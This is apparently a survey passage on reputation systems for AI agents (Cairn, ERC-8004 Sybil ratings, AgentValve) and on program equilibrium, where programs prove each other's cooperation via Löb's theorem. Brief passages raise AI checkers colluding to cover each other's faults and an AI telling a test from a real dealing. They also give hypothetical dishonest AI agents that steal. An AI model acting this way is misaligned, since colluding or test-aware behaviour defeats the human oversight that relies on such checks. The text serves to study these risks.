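Bolton and colleagues trace the gap between rated strangers and fixed partners partly to newcomers. Standard theory predicts no gap, because the buyer knows the seller's full history in both cases. In the rated market, people who bought from a seller with no history ended up with 31 cents on average, less than the 35 they could have kept by not buying. Those who paid a seller who had shipped the previous order ended up with 40. The benefits of trying a newcomer went to later buyers, whereas a buyer who took the same risk with a fixed partner could use what he learned.

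Buyers also trusted a seller less after a different seller had cheated them. If a seller had shipped his last order, buyers paid him 67% of the time when their own last purchase had arrived, but only 58% when another seller had cheated them. An honest seller in such a market loses business when other sellers cheat, and gets only part of the benefit of the goodwill he creates.

Trade collapsed in the last two rounds, both with ratings and between partners, so most of the honesty had depended on future business. Some had not, since sellers with no record to protect still shipped about a third of the time.

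### When nearly every rating is good

Real ratings are incomplete and not always truthful. Resnick and Zeckhauser found that about half of eBay's buyers left a rating, and that only 1% of those ratings were negative. Nearly all the sales may have gone well, but some unhappy buyers may have kept quiet, and others may have left praise in the hope of getting some back. With so few negative ratings, a seller's net score is mostly a count of past customers.

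An operator that wants more informative ratings cannot easily replace its existing system. Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels, who studied two proposals for changing eBay's system, point out that replacing it might erase the reputations that millions of traders had already built.

Popularity can be an even worse guide. *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (Chard, Ellerm and colleagues, 2026) sampled 5,000 of the most active commenters on Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents, and used a language model to grade three comments by each. The grades were almost uncorrelated with karma, the platform's measure of standing (correlation 0.02). Median karma was 117 for agents with low grades and 116 for those with high grades. A second language model largely agreed with the first one's grades, so they were not just noise. However, low grades mostly reflected poor reasoning and self-promotion,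 not fraud, and the study did not test whether a high grade predicts honest dealing.

### From ratings to a score

The Moltbook study tested Cairn, a service that Chard and colleagues built so that AI agents could look up a tool, a data source or another agent before using it and rate it afterwards. Cairn keeps two running totals for each entry, α for good evidence and β for bad. Both start at 1. A rating *s*, from 0 (harmful) to 1 (flawless), adds *s* to α and 1 − *s* to β, or a fraction of those amounts if the rater has only weak evidence. Between ratings, the amount by which each total exceeds 1 halves every three days.

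The average rating is then μ = α/(α + β). If *n* is the amount of evidence that has built up and not yet faded, Cairn's confidence is *c* = *n*/(*n* + 3), and the published score is

*c*μ + (1 − *c*)/2.

With little evidence, the score stays close to one half. A single rating of 0 lowers a newcomer's score only to 0.458. Cairn reports the confidence next to the score so an agent can tell an unknown tool from a mediocre one. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) explains that one number isn't enough because recent conduct should count for more than old conduct, but a longer record should also make the estimate more certain.

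Suppose nine clients in quick succession give Bobble perfect ratings. The table shows what happens next if the tenth client reports a theft, or if no tenth client comes for three days.

| | α | β | Average μ | Confidence *c* | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ratings yet | 1 | 1 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.500 |
| Nine perfect ratings | 10 | 1 | 0.909 | 0.750 | 0.807 |
| Then a reported theft | 10 | 2 | 0.833 | 0.769 | 0.756 |
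| Or three days without ratings | 5.5 | 1 | 0.846 | 0.600 | 0.708 |

Three days without business lower Bobble's score more than a theft does. To stay at 0.8, it would need about two flawless ratings every day. Letting ratings fade this fast makes sense for web services, which agents call constantly and which can break overnight, but for a firm that looks after savings, Alice would need a version that counts old ratings for much longer. Fast fading also helps thieves, because a reported theft loses 99.9% of its weight after a month without business.

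In simulations by Chard and colleagues, some agents answered correctly for a while and then gave only wrong answers. Cairn caught 95% of them before the simulation ended. Other agents then mostly avoided them, the evidence against them faded, and they drew new customers, who had to receive wrong answers before Cairn could catch the agents again. This is close to the cycle that Liu and Skrzypacz predicted for firms whose customers see only recent dealings.

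Caution also made liars harder to detect. Cairn's accuracy at identifying persistent liars, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 1.00 when agents chose partners at random but 0.07 when they refused to deal with anyone below a minimum score and confidence. A liar whom nobody uses gets no more ratings. The rule may still protect the agents that follow it, but somebody else has to try out the newcomers, as in the student experiment.

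The simulations also included slanderers, who gave everyone else the lowest rating. They did little damage while they were a minority, but as they approached half the population, nearly every honest agent came to look like a liar.

### An open registry

Honest raters are hard to keep in the majority if anyone can create new raters. *ERC-8004*, the Ethereum standard for AI agents that deal with strangers, faces this problem because it keeps its records on public blockchains that anyone can write to. It went live in January 2026 and defines three registries:

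- The identity registry gives each agent a numbered token, which links to a file describing the agent and its services. The owner can sell the token, and the agent's ratings stay attached to it.
- The reputation registry holds feedback. Any account except the agent's owner or operators can attach a number and two labels of its choice to an agent, for a small network fee. It can add a link to evidence of a dealing, but it doesn't have to.
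- The validation registry is for independent checks of an agent's work, such as re-execution or proofs.

Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected every identity and feedback record on the Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain (BSC) and Base blockchains up to 13 May 2026. They found 173,473 registered agents and about 155,000 feedback records in total, but no working validation registry on any of the three chains.

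| | Ethereum | BSC | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Records with no evidence of a dealing | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no feedback once flagged records are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
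| Median cost of lifting a score to 90 | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Most of the registered agents had little more than a name. On Ethereum, 53% had no link to a file. On BSC, most had a valid file, but nearly 50,000 registrations used the same stock description of a trading agent. Even the figures for agents that list a service overstate how many are usable, because a listed service may not work.

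The registry had grown to more than 550,000 identities by October 2026, over three times the May total, according to a count cited in *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026). The two counts may not cover the same blockchains, and the October figure does not show how many of the agents are active.

### Four conditions for a usable score

Xiong and colleagues set four conditions for relying on a score:

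- The ratings that go into it measure the same thing on the same scale.
- A dishonest minority cannot move it at will.
- Each rating reflects a real dealing.
- Manipulating it costs more than the manipulator could gain.

They found that the raw average of an agent's feedback met none of them.

Scales varied even under a single label. Ratings labelled "review" on Ethereum had a median of 4, but a quarter of them were 86 or higher, apparently because some reviewers rated out of 5 and others out of 100. On Base, 730 records contained revenue figures, which ran into the thousands. An average that combines these figures with ratings has no clear meaning.

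The registry also accepts almost any number, positive or negative, so one extreme rating can outweigh all the others. If an agent has *n* ratings with average *m*, a single rating of (*n* + 1)τ − *nm* moves the average to any target τ. The agent with the most feedback had 1,552 records averaging 99.9. One rating of about −155,000 would have brought its average to zero.

Limiting ratings to a maximum of 100 would prevent this trick but would not make manipulation expensive. To raise an agent's average from *m* to τ when it already has *n* ratings, an attacker would need *n*(τ − *m*)/(100 − τ) perfect ratings. If Bobble had ten ratings averaging 80 and wanted an average of 90, it would need ten more, costing about three cents in total on Base. Most real agents have so little feedback that one perfect rating lifts the median agent's average to 90.

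The reviewers also probably included few customers. Only 6.2% of reviewers on Base had ever made the type of digital-dollar transfer that agents there use for payments, even though the researchers counted payments to anyone.

Among the agents on Base whose income the researchers could trace, the median total income was $0.70. That is 259 times the cost of changing a score, but there is still little to steal so far. The study did not establish that anyone had lost money by relying on a false score.

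The Sybil figures in the table rest mainly on whether reviewers' accounts were first funded from the same source, which Xiong and colleagues treated as a sign of fakes. This rule could flag innocent people, such as strangers who withdrew money from the same exchange. It also misses some fakes because it leaves out accounts first funded by a smart contract, a program that runs on the blockchain. One operator on Base used such a contract to fund 80 accounts. Each account gave a score of 100 to ten agents, and 79 of the accounts never did anything again.

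On the BSC blockchain, one account had funded 20 reviewers who wrote 21,863 ratings, about three quarters of all feedback. Most were scores of exactly 70, and 6,295 of them arrived within 24 hours. Real customers are very unlikely to have written these, so the overall picture on BSC hardly depends on how accurate a clue shared funding is.

Among agents that still had some ratings after the researchers removed the flagged ones, the mass-produced feedback had raised scores by a median of 11 points on Ethereum and lowered them by a median of 9 points on BSC. The median effect on Base was close to zero. The Ethereum pattern looks like promotion, while much of the rest looks like software filling in ratings in bulk. The records don't show whether anybody paid for the ratings.

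If a score measured something real about an agent, the agent should score similarly on different blockchains. But for 159 agents rated on both BSC and Base, the correlation between the two scores was 0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero. This result does not depend on any assumptions about Sybils.

### The designers' defence

According to Xiong and colleagues, the *ERC-8004* specification warns that unfiltered averages are open to Sybil attacks. Its summary function requires users to name the reviewers whose feedback should count, and lets them select a single label. The designers expected other services to build more sophisticated scores from the raw records, including ratings of the reviewers themselves, and never meant users to rely on the raw average. Some developers have started building such scores. Helixa, for example, ignores the raw average and calculates its own score for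 agents on Base.

Letting a service choose which records to count is a good defense against the attack with one absurdly large number, since a sensible service would discard that number. It helps less with the lack of real customers, because filtering can't recover information that nobody supplied. On Base, most rated agents have no records left after filtering. Naming trusted reviewers also requires knowing some, and a newcomer like Alice doesn't. A system for rating reviewers would help her, but according to Xiong and colleagues, it did not yet exist.

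### Payments, medians and stakes

Xiong and colleagues recommend that each rating refer to a payment that anyone can verify. The optional evidence field does not achieve this, because a reviewer can write anything in it. On Base, Xiong and colleagues flagged 92.6% of the records that declared a proof of payment and the same share of records with no evidence.

Verifying the payments would give only limited protection, because Bobble could pay itself from a second account, and a fake review would then cost it only the transaction fees. eBay already required a completed sale, and the researchers got around that rule by having their fictitious buyers purchase from sellers the team controlled. A payment requirement deters fake reviews mainly when someone outside the scheme keeps a substantial part of the money.

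Replacing the average with the median, the middle rating, would limit the effect of a single extreme rating. An attacker would then need about as many fake ratings as there are honest ones. But the average rated agent on Base has only 4.3 ratings, so five fakes, costing less than two cents in total, would usually be enough. Limiting how much each account can contribute has the same weakness, because accounts are cheap. The researchers therefore suggest limiting each source of funds instead. That would catch the crude schemes they found, though a careful attacker could fund its accounts separately.

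They also suggest that influencing a score should cost more as more money depends on it. For instance, a reviewer might put down a deposit and lose it if a dispute shows that the review was false. To protect Alice, influencing Bobble's score would have to cost more than the $150,000 Bobble would steal from her. Few honest customers would tie up that much money to leave a review. Someone would also have to settle the disputes, which would be hard because Bobble's thefts look like malfunctions.

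### Limiting the loss instead

Zhang and colleagues propose AgentValve, a system that limits how much money honest agents can have at risk with a group of cheats at any one time, however many identities the cheats create. It is not designed to produce an accurate score.

AgentValve starts from the maximum-flow idea, with trust measured in money. In the earlier example, if the units are thousands of dollars, Alice can pay Bobble at most $4,000, with $3,000 going through Carol and $1,000 through Dan. AgentValve reserves the trust that each payment uses, so Bobble's Sybils can't each claim the same $4,000. If Alice pays one of the Sybils $3,000 through Carol, only the $1,000 through Dan remains for Bobble and all the other Sybils together.

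What happens to the reserved trust depends on Alice's verdict:

- If she is satisfied, AgentValve releases it and adds a direct link from her to the seller, worth as much as the payment.
- If she gives a neutral verdict or lets the deadline pass, AgentValve releases it and adds nothing.
- If she complains, the reserved trust disappears permanently.

Zhang and colleagues tested AgentValve with up to 10,000 false identities, partly on a network they built from real Ethereum payments. When they based spending limits on a global count of positive ratings, the amount at risk grew in proportion to the number of false identities, but under AgentValve it stayed the same. A typical payment costs between 4 and 21 cents to process, which is too much for purchases of a few cents but trivial for larger ones.

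The bigger problem is lost trade. The researchers sampled payments of up to about $12 between agents in the Ethereum network. In 44% of cases, no route through the existing links could carry the payment, and even under the most generous settings they tried, the system approved only half of all requests. In a denser artificial network, it approved nearly all requests under the same settings. The system may therefore suit a mature market better than the current one.

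AgentValve lets newcomers in through a set of accounts that everyone has to trust from the start. A new seller can buy a link from one of these accounts, paying a non-refundable dollar for each dollar of trust. Under this rule, Bobble would have to pay $100,000 before Alice could hand over her $100,000 in savings. An honest Bobble would need four dealings to earn that back. But if Bobble were dishonest, it could take $150,000 in a single theft, made up of Alice's savings and the $50,000 profit, and still come out $50,000 ahead.

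A seller can also earn trust by doing honest work, so the reputation milking that Hu and Rong describe is still possible. But Bobble would need many satisfied customers before it could take a large sum, and payments among its own Sybils would not count.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their limit caps the money at risk at any one moment, not total losses over time. This matters most when a thief hides the theft. If Alice believes Bobble's AI malfunctioned and leaves no complaint, the reserved trust becomes available again when the deadline passes, and Bobble can use it to rob the next client.

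## How can programs cooperate by reading each other's code?

AgentValve limits how much Alice can lose to a thief. If she can read Bobble's program, she may be able to avoid thieves altogether, because Bobble then has to submit an honest AI to get her business. She could also leave the decision to her own program, which hands over her savings only if it can prove from Bobble's source code that the AI will cooperate.

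In Alice's game, only she needs to read anything. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, where both players are tempted to cheat, each program has to predict the other, and the other's action may depend on that prediction. Most of the theory deals with this harder case. With the payoffs that Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) use in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, the game is:

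| | Second player cooperates | Second player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **First player cooperates** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **First player defects** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

### Submitting a program instead of an action

In a program game, each player submits a program. Each program receives the other's source code and chooses an action, and the players get the payoffs for those two actions. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs where neither player would gain by submitting a different program if the other player's stayed the same.

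Moshe Tennenholtz named the idea in *Program Equilibrium* (2004). Preston McAfee (1984), J. V. Howard (1988) and Ariel Rubinstein (1998) had already studied games in which programs read each other's code, according to *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022). *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) applies the theory to companies that read each other's bylaws instead of code. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) suggests that the theory could also cover prompts that language models carry out.

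In the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who switches from cooperating to defecting raises their payoff by 1, because the other player's action stays the same. In a program game, the other program can read the changed code and respond to it, so switching to defection may lower the player's payoff overall.

### Cooperating with an exact copy

All four of these writers used the same program, which compares the opponent's source code with its own, then cooperates if they are identical and defects if they are not. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues call it CliqueBot in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014). If both players submit CliqueBot, each gets 2. A player who submits anything else faces defection and gets at most 0, so neither gains by switching, and the players can cooperate even in a game they play only once.

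This breaks very easily, as Critch (2016) points out in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*. Suppose the second player's copy ends with a comment, a note for human readers that the computer ignores:

```
if opponent_code == my_code:
    cooperate
else:
    defect
# last reviewed on Monday
```

Adding a comment to one program makes the two texts differ by one line, so neither program recognises the other as a copy. Both defect and get 0 instead of 2, although the comment changes none of the instructions. The same happens if one player writes in Python and the other in C++. Barasz and colleagues expect a population of such programs to end up in "an all-out war between incompatible cliques". A designer could add a list of other acceptable programs, but somebody would have to vet each of them in advance, so the list wouldn't help with a stranger's program.

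### Cooperating on the strength of a proof

Barasz and colleagues proposed FairBot, a program whose choice depends on what the opponent will do rather than on how the opponent's code is written. FairBot searches for a proof that the opponent will cooperate with it, cooperates if one exists, and otherwise defects. The proof has to follow from Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms about whole numbers. These axioms can also describe programs, because every program can be encoded as a number.

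FairBot cooperates only when there is a proof that its opponent will cooperate too. If the axioms are sound, everything they prove is true, so no opponent can exploit FairBot by defecting while it cooperates.

Less obviously, two FairBots also cooperate with each other, as Vladimir Slepnev first showed. Each will cooperate only if it can prove that the other will, and neither has any instruction to go first. The first would seem to have to prove that the second will prove that the first will prove, and so on forever, so one would expect both searches to fail and both programs to defect. When Critch and colleagues put a version of this problem to around 100 computer science graduate students and faculty members, about 95% answered that both programs would defect.

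The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Write □P for the statement "P has a proof". Löb's theorem says that if the axioms prove □P → P ("if P has a proof, then P is true"), they also prove P. If the axioms are sound, □P → P is true for every statement P, but the axioms can prove it only for statements that they already prove. For instance, if they could prove "if 0 = 1 has a proof, then 0 = 1 is true", they would also prove 0 = 1. This is a form of Kurt Gödel's result that arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency.

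Critch and colleagues mention a story by the logician Raymond Smullyan about a cure that works only if the patient believes in it. A patient who knows this and reasons as Löb's theorem requires will come to believe in the cure, and it will work. Similarly, a proof that the two FairBots cooperate would make them cooperate.

Let P be the statement that both FairBots cooperate. With Löb's own proof written out, the argument is:

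| Step | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | □P → P | If P has a proof, each FairBot can prove that the other cooperates, so both cooperate. |
| 2 | Ψ ↔ (□Ψ → P) | Construct a sentence Ψ that means "if this sentence has a proof, both cooperate". |
| 3 | □Ψ → □(□Ψ → P) | A proof of Ψ gives a proof of what Ψ means. |
| 4 | □Ψ → □□Ψ | Checking a proof of Ψ gives a proof that Ψ has a proof. |
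| 5 | □Ψ → □P | Combining the proofs from steps 3 and 4 gives a proof of P. |
| 6 | □Ψ → P | This follows from steps 5 and 1. |
| 7 | Ψ | Step 6 is exactly what Ψ means, so Ψ is true. |
| 8 | □Ψ | Steps 1 to 7 are a proof of Ψ. |
| 9 | P | By steps 6 and 8, both cooperate. |

Only step 1 depends on how the programs work. The other steps would apply to any statement that a proof would make true. Ψ avoids an infinite regress by referring to itself, which takes a finite number of symbols. Each program cooperates only after finding a proof that the other will cooperate.

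Because step 1 requires so little, two FairBots cooperate even if their designers wrote them in different languages or gave them somewhat different axioms.

### Taking advantage of unconditional cooperators

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates. This earns FairBot a payoff of 2, when defecting would earn it 3, and Barasz and colleagues consider this a flaw. They compare CooperateBot to a cold virus that could mutate and make its host much sicker but doesn't, and point out that people feel no obligation to repay the virus by infecting their friends.

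A program called PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove both that the opponent will cooperate with it and that the opponent would defect against DefectBot, a program that always defects. CooperateBot fails the second test, so PrudentBot defects against it. PrudentBot still cooperates with FairBot and with copies of itself, and no program can exploit it. CooperateBots would do badly in a population with many PrudentBots, and DefectBots would then have fewer programs to exploit.

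PrudentBot's second test needs an extra axiom. FairBot defects against DefectBot because there is no proof that DefectBot will cooperate. To prove that no such proof exists, PrudentBot has to rule out a contradiction in the axioms of arithmetic, since contradictory axioms prove everything. Those axioms can't prove their own consistency, so PrudentBot runs the second search with an added axiom that they are consistent.

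PrudentBot isn't the best program against every opponent, and no program could be, because an opponent can punish any feature of a program's code.

### Proofs of limited length

A computer cannot run FairBot as defined above, because no method can decide for every statement whether it has a proof. The practical version searches every string of up to *k* characters for one that proves the opponent will cooperate. Critch and colleagues call this program DUPOC, for "defect unless proof of cooperation", and Duclaux and colleagues call it DupocBot. If *k* is only 10, DupocBot defects even against CooperateBot, because no proof is that short.

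In a 2019 journal article, Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. It implies that two DupocBots cooperate if *k* is large enough. The main reason is that the argument in the table has a fixed number of steps, and *k* appears in it only as a number written in digits. The proof's length therefore grows roughly with the number of digits in *k*, while the allowed length grows with *k* itself, so the proof fits when *k* is large enough.

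Critch also proved that two programs with different designs will cooperate if each cooperates whenever it finds a proof that the other will, and each allows for longer proofs about opponents with longer code. Critch and colleagues describe a random version that doesn't need to be certain its opponent will cooperate. It looks for a proof that the opponent cooperates with at least a given probability and, if it finds one, cooperates with that probability itself. If the probability is 95%, two such programs both cooperate at least 90% of the time.

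DupocBot defects against an honest program if the program's code is so tangled that DupocBot can't find a proof of cooperation within its limit. Critch and colleagues count this as an advantage, because it rewards designers for making cooperation easy to verify. But some useful programs may be impossible to write that way. Cooper and colleagues point out that it may be difficult or impossible to prove what a large neural network will do.

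Searching through every string would also take impractically long, since the number of strings grows exponentially with their length. Critch and colleagues suggest checking a likely proof first. If the first string that both DupocBots check is the proof that they cooperate, they finish in a fraction of a second. Bobble could presumably send such a proof with its code, and Alice would then only have to check it.

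### Running the opponent's program

Alice could also run Bobble's program to see what it does. But if Bobble's program works the same way, it will run hers, which will run Bobble's again, and neither will ever finish. Caspar Oesterheld's *Robust Program Equilibrium* (2019) solves this by adding a small probability, ε, that the program cooperates without looking at the opponent. The rest of the time, it runs the opponent's program with itself as the other player and copies its move.

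Suppose both players submit this program with ε set to 5%. Each run has a 5% chance of ending the chain of simulations, so the chain lasts 20 runs on average. The last program in the chain cooperates, the program simulating it copies that move, and so on back to the start. Both players therefore always cooperate, although each program cooperates without simulating the other only one time in 20.

An opponent that defects can sometimes exploit the program. DefectBot gets 3 from it 5% of the time and 0 otherwise, for an average of 0.15, far less than the 2 it could get by cooperating. With these payoffs, defecting is no better than cooperating as long as ε is at most two thirds. But the program can handle opponents whose code nobody understands, because it only has to run them.

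Cooper and colleagues describe the chain of simulations as an imaginary repeated game that ends with probability ε in each round. Each program responds to what the other did in the previous round, so simulation gives two strangers something like a history with each other.

Copying one simulated run would not protect Alice if Bobble's AI acts at random. Suppose the AI cooperates 60% of the time, and Alice trusts it whenever it cooperates in a single test. Bobble then earns 45 (in thousands of dollars) on average, compared with 25 for an honest AI, and Alice loses 15. She can do better by requiring *n* tests in a row without a theft. If the AI steals with a small probability *x*, Bobble gains about 125*x* from the extra thefts but loses about 25*nx* because Alice sometimes sees a theft in a test and walks away. Honesty is therefore Bobble's best policy if *n* is at least 5. When theft was always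 detected, a reputation kept Bobble honest if it expected at least five further dealings. Five simulated dealings can therefore replace five real ones, provided that the AI can't tell a test from a real dealing.

Simulation gets harder with more than two players. If each program simulates two others, and each of those simulates two more, the number of runs grows exponentially. Deciding whom to punish is also hard, because a player who defects in a simulation may only be punishing somebody else. Cooper and colleagues solve both problems by giving all the programs the same list of random numbers. Each program uses the list to determine how many rounds of simulation to run, and passes on a shortened list so that the simulated programs run fewer. Without shared random numbers, no simulation method can sustain all the outcomes that Tennenholtz's exact-copy programs can.

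### Programs from different designers

A stranger's program will probably not use the same method as Alice's. Oesterheld checked whether five types of program cooperate with each other: CliqueBot, DupocBot, PrudentBot, the simulating program, and CIMCIC, a program by Critch and colleagues that cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation implies the opponent's. CliqueBot doesn't cooperate with any of the others. The other four cooperate with each other, and every pair of them is an equilibrium.

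PrudentBot and the simulating program can fail to cooperate if PrudentBot is too strict about how its opponents treat DefectBot. With ε at 5%, the simulating program cooperates with DefectBot 5% of the time. If PrudentBot requires its opponents to defect against DefectBot at least 99% of the time, it will defect against the simulating program, which will then mostly copy the defection. Both designers meant their programs to cooperate with programs like these, but the 99% requirement prevents it.

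Oesterheld's proofs mostly ignore limits on proof length. This matters little for DupocBot but, as it turns out, a great deal for PrudentBot.

### A computer-checked theory

This kind of reasoning is easy to get wrong. Critch and colleagues describe a program that defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent will defect". As an easy exercise, they ask what it does against CooperateBot, and they answer that it cooperates. Duclaux and colleagues proved that it defects against everyone if the limit on proof length is large enough. In logic, an if-statement counts as true when its condition is false, so a proof that the program defects would also prove the if-statement and make the program defect. Löb's theorem then implies that such a proof exists.

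To prevent such errors, Duclaux and colleagues wrote the theory in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. AI agents wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines in about two months.

CupodBot ("cooperate unless proof of defection") is the mirror image of DupocBot. Two CupodBots with a large enough limit defect against each other, even though CupodBot sounds more cooperative than DupocBot because it gives opponents the benefit of the doubt. A proof that both defect would make both defect, so by Löb's theorem there is such a proof. This result settles a question that Critch and colleagues had left open about the two programs. They therefore advise institutions to adopt a policy like DupocBot's before revealing their inner workings.

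When DupocBot meets CupodBot, it searches for a proof that CupodBot will cooperate, while CupodBot searches for a proof that DupocBot will defect. Duclaux and colleagues designed their proof system so that swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout a valid proof gives another valid proof of the same length. The swap also turns each program into the other, so either both searches succeed or both fail. If both succeeded, DupocBot would cooperate while CupodBot defected, which is impossible because no program can exploit DupocBot. Both searches therefore fail, so DupocBot defects and gets 3 while CupodBot cooperates and loses 1. Critch and colleagues had conjectured this result but noted that the symmetry might not hold inside the proof checker. Duclaux and colleagues proved it for a system in which the symmetry does hold.

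Duclaux and colleagues studied the 78 possible pairings of 12 programs, including each program with itself, and determined the outcome of 69. In the other nine, the outcome depends on whether one program can prove that another program's search fails. CupodTrollBot, for example, defects if it can prove that its opponent is CupodBot, and otherwise cooperates. It cooperates with DupocBot because no such proof exists. To cooperate in return, DupocBot would have to prove in at most *k* characters that there is no such proof of up to *k* characters. Nobody knows whether it can. Showing that it can would also settle an open problem in logic about how long a proof in arithmetic must be to show that arithmetic has no short contradictions.

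The same problem affects PrudentBot, which has to prove that its opponent's search for a proof about DefectBot fails. An extra axiom solved this when proofs could be any length. Duclaux and colleagues built a PrudentBot with the same length limit on both of its proof searches, but whether it cooperates with DupocBot, or even with a copy of itself, depends on the unsolved problem. DupocBot does cooperate with copies of itself, so it is the safer choice for now.

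### Equilibria among eight programs

Duclaux and colleagues then restricted players to eight programs: CooperateBot, DefectBot, DupocBot, CupodBot and four that run the opponent against simple programs before choosing a move. For example, TitForTatBot does whatever its opponent would do to CooperateBot, and OBot cooperates only if its opponent would cooperate with both CooperateBot and DefectBot. Players could also choose among the programs at random.

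The researchers found 21 "extreme" equilibria, which are the corner points of the full set. They fall into three groups:

| | Extreme equilibria | Chance that both cooperate | Average payoff to each player | Programs in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full cooperation | 16 | 100% | 2 | DupocBot, alone or with CooperateBot, TitForTatBot or both |
| Partial cooperation | 1 | 61% | 1.5 | CooperateBot, OBot and EBot, another of the simulating programs |
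| Full defection | 4 | 0% | 0 | DefectBot, alone or with OBot |

In every fully cooperative equilibrium, both players use DupocBot at least one ninth of the time, and no other program appears in all of these equilibria. DupocBot makes it unprofitable to exploit the more trusting programs. Suppose a player chooses CooperateBot two thirds of the time and DupocBot one third. An opponent who submits DefectBot gets 3 against CooperateBot and 0 against DupocBot, for an average of 2, the same as it would get by cooperating. If the player chose CooperateBot any more often, the opponent would do better by defecting.

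Two of the nine unsolved pairs involve programs in this group. The table assumes that DupocBot fails to find the proofs it needs. If it finds them, two more partly cooperative equilibria appear, but full cooperation and full defection both remain equilibria.

### Cooperation is one outcome among many

Readable code, like a reputation, makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, because a player whose opponent has submitted DefectBot can't get more than 0 with any program. More generally, any equilibrium of the original game in which players choose definite actions is still an equilibrium when they submit programs that take those actions and ignore each other's code. If Alice's program always walks away, it makes no difference how honest Bobble's program is.

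To study which equilibrium a population would reach, Duclaux and colleagues simulated 1,000 populations, each starting with a random mixture of the eight programs. Programs with above-average payoffs became more common. All 1,000 populations ended in full cooperation. The share fell to 97.5% when the researchers added CupodTrollBot and a similar program that singles out DupocBot, and to 95.9% when they assumed the opposite answer for the two unsolved pairs. These results are encouraging, but every population started with some DupocBots. In a population made up almost entirely of DefectBots, DupocBot gains an advantage only when it meets another DupocBot.

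Cooperation between programs isn't always good for everyone else. Duclaux and colleagues are interested in it partly because AI systems that are supposed to check each other's work might cooperate by covering up each other's faults.

Tennenholtz proved that program equilibria can also sustain many other outcomes. The players can reach any pair of average payoffs that they could get by choosing their actions independently, provided that neither gets less than they could secure against an opponent trying to minimize their payoff. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, the first player's program could always cooperate while the second player's program defected 60% of the time. The first player would get 0.2 on average and the second 2.6. If each program defects against any program except the agreed one, the first player can't improve on 0.2 by switching programs, because any other program would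 get 0 at best.

As with reputation, Bobble would rather steal occasionally than never. It could submit an AI that steals from Alice 19% of the time, and always steals from anyone whose program demands better terms. Alice would still gain slightly on average, whereas walking away would get her nothing. If instead her program accepts only complete honesty, and Bobble's is honest, they get 25 each. Both pairs of programs are equilibria, and reading code doesn't determine which one the players will choose. Barasz and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap in their own theory, since in other games programs like FairBot leave the players with a bargaining problem and no way to resolve it.

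They also warn against concluding that intelligent agents will cooperate in a real Prisoner's Dilemma. Their theorems show that this kind of cooperation is possible, but not that it is practical. They think the most artificial assumption is that the players can exchange source code with perfect reliability.

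## What if inspection is costly, partial or mistaken?

The theory of programs that read each other's code mostly assumes that reading is free and reveals everything. Suppose instead that Alice has to pay a programmer $7,000 to run Bobble's AI in a sandbox and find out whether it will rob her, so her inspection cost *c*, in thousands of dollars, is 7. Kovařík and colleagues worked out how such a cost changes the game if the inspection is always right and the AI can't react to it.

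### Paying to look

If Alice inspected every AI and Bobble submitted only honest ones, she would get 18 and Bobble 25, but this arrangement is unstable. When Bobble is always honest, inspections never change what Alice does, so she can save the 7 by trusting blindly, and once she does, Bobble will steal.

So in equilibrium, both choose at random. Let *d* be the chance that Bobble submits a dishonest AI and *s* the chance that Alice inspects.

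- If Alice inspects, she trusts only an honest AI and gets 25(1 − *d*) − 7 on average. If she trusts blindly, she gets 25(1 − *d*) − 100*d*. The two are equal when *d* is 7%.
- If Bobble is honest, it gets 25. If it is dishonest, it gets 150 when Alice doesn't inspect and nothing when she does, or 150(1 − *s*) on average. The two are equal when *s* is 5/6.

At these rates, neither side can gain by changing its behaviour. Alice gains 16.25 on average and Bobble gains 25, while both would get nothing if she walked away. If every AI were honest and Alice never inspected, she would gain 25. The difference of 8.75 consists of 5.83 spent on inspections, 1.75 in profits lost because some AIs are dishonest, and 1.17 in stolen savings. About one deal in 86 ends in theft.

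Walking away is also still an equilibrium. If Bobble plans to steal at least 72% of the time, Alice would find an honest AI too rarely to recover the cost of inspection, so she walks away without inspecting.

It seems natural that Alice would inspect more often if inspections were cheaper, but she doesn't:

| Inspection cost | How often Alice inspects | How often Bobble is dishonest | Alice's average gain | Bobble's average gain |
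|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 1% | 23.75 | 25 |
| 7 | 83% | 7% | 16.25 | 25 |
| 15 | 83% | 15% | 6.25 | 25 |
| Above 20 | Never, because she walks away | At least 20% | 0 | 0 |

Alice has to inspect just often enough to leave Bobble indifferent between honesty and theft. That rate doesn't depend on what she pays the programmer, because the fee doesn't affect Bobble's payoffs. If a lower fee led her to inspect more, Bobble would stop stealing, and she would have no reason to inspect. Cheaper inspection therefore leads to fewer thefts. A bigger temptation would change the inspection rate. If a theft brought Bobble 250, for example, Alice would have to inspect 90% of the time. Kovařík and colleagues proved that the same pattern holds in other two-player games, except at a limited number of costs where the equilibrium changes abruptly.

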